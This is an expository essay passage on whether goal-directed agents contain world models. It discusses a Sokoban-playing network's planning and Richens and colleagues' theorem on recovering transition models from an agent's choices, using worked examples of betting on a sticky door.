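The network does much of what Papineau's apple-tree primate can't. It combines facts about pushing, walls and positions to plan a new sequence of familiar pushes. That sequence has never earned it a reward, because the network has not encountered the level before.

The network's goal is harder to find. Some of the grids mark where the targets are, and this information is explicit in the sense that it can combine with any arrangement of walls and boxes and lead to a push in any direction. But the weights turn it directly into the start of a route for a box. Each mark represents both that a target is there and that a box should be brought to it, so Millikan would call it a pushmi-pullyu representation, like the hen's food call.

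The network can predict where pushing will take a box, but it uses this ability only to fill targets. If the rules changed so that a box on a target lost points, the network would keep filling targets until further training changed its weights, because its input includes the board but not the reward. An animal with a similar mind could find its way to fruit even in a forest it had never visited, but couldn't use the same knowledge to find shade.

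The network also does not separately represent its reason to be quick. Training penalised every move, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no record of route lengths that the network could use to choose the shortest. It usually takes the shorter route because, during planning, a short route connects a box to a target sooner and then suppresses its rivals. The researchers exploited this mechanism to make the network take the longer of two routes. The preference for short routes is embodied in how the network plans, just as the primate's knowledge of apple trees is embodied in its habit of shaking them.

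A network with one goal might still represent that goal separately, but it would gain nothing from doing so in training, since there is no other goal to swap in. An experimenter could make a separate representation useful by adding a signal indicating, for each level, whether to fill the targets, keep boxes off them or clear a path to an exit. If damaging the weights that encode knowledge about pushing then impaired performance on all three tasks, the network would probably be using the same knowledge for each.

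### Agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues proved a theorem about agents that have many goals. An observer can use these agents' choices to recover a model, which is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the probabilities of moving between them don't change over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions, sees the whole state and never acts at random. The agent's goals are sequences such as "reach the door, push it, and find it open", or a choice between such sequences. For every goal up to a certain length, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

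The method gives the agent a choice between two bets. With the sticky door that opens on 70% of tries, for example, the agent might be able to reach its goal either by opening the door several times in a row or by failing to open it once. Its first move commits it to one or the other.

| Openings in a row | Chance of that | Chance of one failure | Best choice | What the choice reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
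| 3 | 34% | 30% | The openings | The door opens more than 68% of the time |
| 4 | 24% | 30% | The failure | The door opens less than 72% of the time |

An observer who sees only these two choices can infer that the door's chance of opening is between 68% and 72%. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, by Santiago Cifuentes, introduced this version of the method and showed that goals with just two alternatives are enough.

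The original proof instead looks for the number of openings, k, at which the agent switches bets. An imperfect agent blurs this point, as the chances for ten tries at the same door show:

| k | More than k openings | k or fewer | Best agent chooses | An agent that succeeds half as often may choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 15% | More | More |
| 6 | 65% | 35% | More | Either |
| 7 | 38% | 62% | k or fewer | Either |
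| 8 | 15% | 85% | k or fewer | k or fewer |

The weaker agent can choose wrongly when the bets are close, but not at k = 5 or k = 8. So we can infer even from its choices that the door opens roughly 60% to 80% of the time.

This also explains the form of the error bound, √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))), where p is the door's true chance of opening. Each try takes two steps, one to reach the door and push it and one to see the result, so a goal of n steps allows (n − 1)/2 tries. The share of tries that succeed typically varies by about √(p(1 − p) / tries), and the bound enlarges this amount to allow for an imperfect agent. With ten tries and δ = ½, the bound is about 0.2, and four times as many tries would halve it.

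### Why immediate goals reveal so little

The theorem does not apply to an agent that cares only about what happens next. Suppose such an agent has two doors and wants one open right now. If it pushes the left door, we learn only that the left door is more likely to open than the right. The chances could be 70% and 40%, or 7% and 4%. Longer goals are informative because they let us compare outcomes for the same door, weighing several openings against a failure.

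An agent with only immediate goals may contain a model, but it could do just as well without one if it knew which action was best for each result.

Sokoban fits neither case. The network pursues a goal that takes many steps, but it has only one kind of goal, so nobody can offer it the bets that the proof requires. The game also breaks the assumption that every state is reachable, since a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. The proof needs that assumption because the agent has to return to the same door repeatedly. Restarting the level could serve the same purpose. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav extend the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings but can start again.

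The two cases also demand different abilities. Cifuentes points out that the goals in the proof require no clever movement, because they have no time limit and an agent can wander at random until it reaches the door. The only hard part is judging which bet is better. In Sokoban, the result of every push is certain, so the agent has no bets to compare, and the hard part is finding a sequence of pushes that works. An agent that passes the theorem's test could therefore still fail at Sokoban.

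### How much competence is realistic?

The theorem requires the agent to be reasonably good at every goal of a given length. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that an agent without memory can't meet this standard for goals of every length unless it is perfect, because small flaws build up. An agent that is 99% as likely as the best possible agent to complete each of 100 stages is only 37% as likely to complete them all, and it does worse on longer goals.

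They therefore require only that the agent do well on goals that depend on one action and its result, and show that a model of that action can then be accurate even if the agent knows nothing about everything else. For example, an animal might reveal a precise model of the trees it feeds in but no model of the river it never crosses.

An experiment by Richens and colleagues suggests that their own method works despite such gaps too. They trained agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. Yet the model the researchers recovered was accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

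### A model without a place, a goal without an owner

The proof uses only an agent's choices, so it can't show whether the agent consults a map or a huge table of responses. The Sokoban studies, by contrast, found facts about pushing in particular weights and showed, by altering the network's plan, that the network uses it. But the same weights also build the plan, so the facts aren't in a separate store.

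The theorem also assumes that agents receive each goal from outside, as an instruction, and its proof works by changing the instruction while everything else stays the same. An evolutionary account has to explain where goals come from in an animal that nobody instructs. Hunger and thirst could partly take the place of instructions, since they change what the animal wants without changing what it knows about its surroundings. But a few drives supply only a few goals, and a thirsty rat needs to know which action brings a drink, not whether a lever is more likely to work three times in a row than to fail once.
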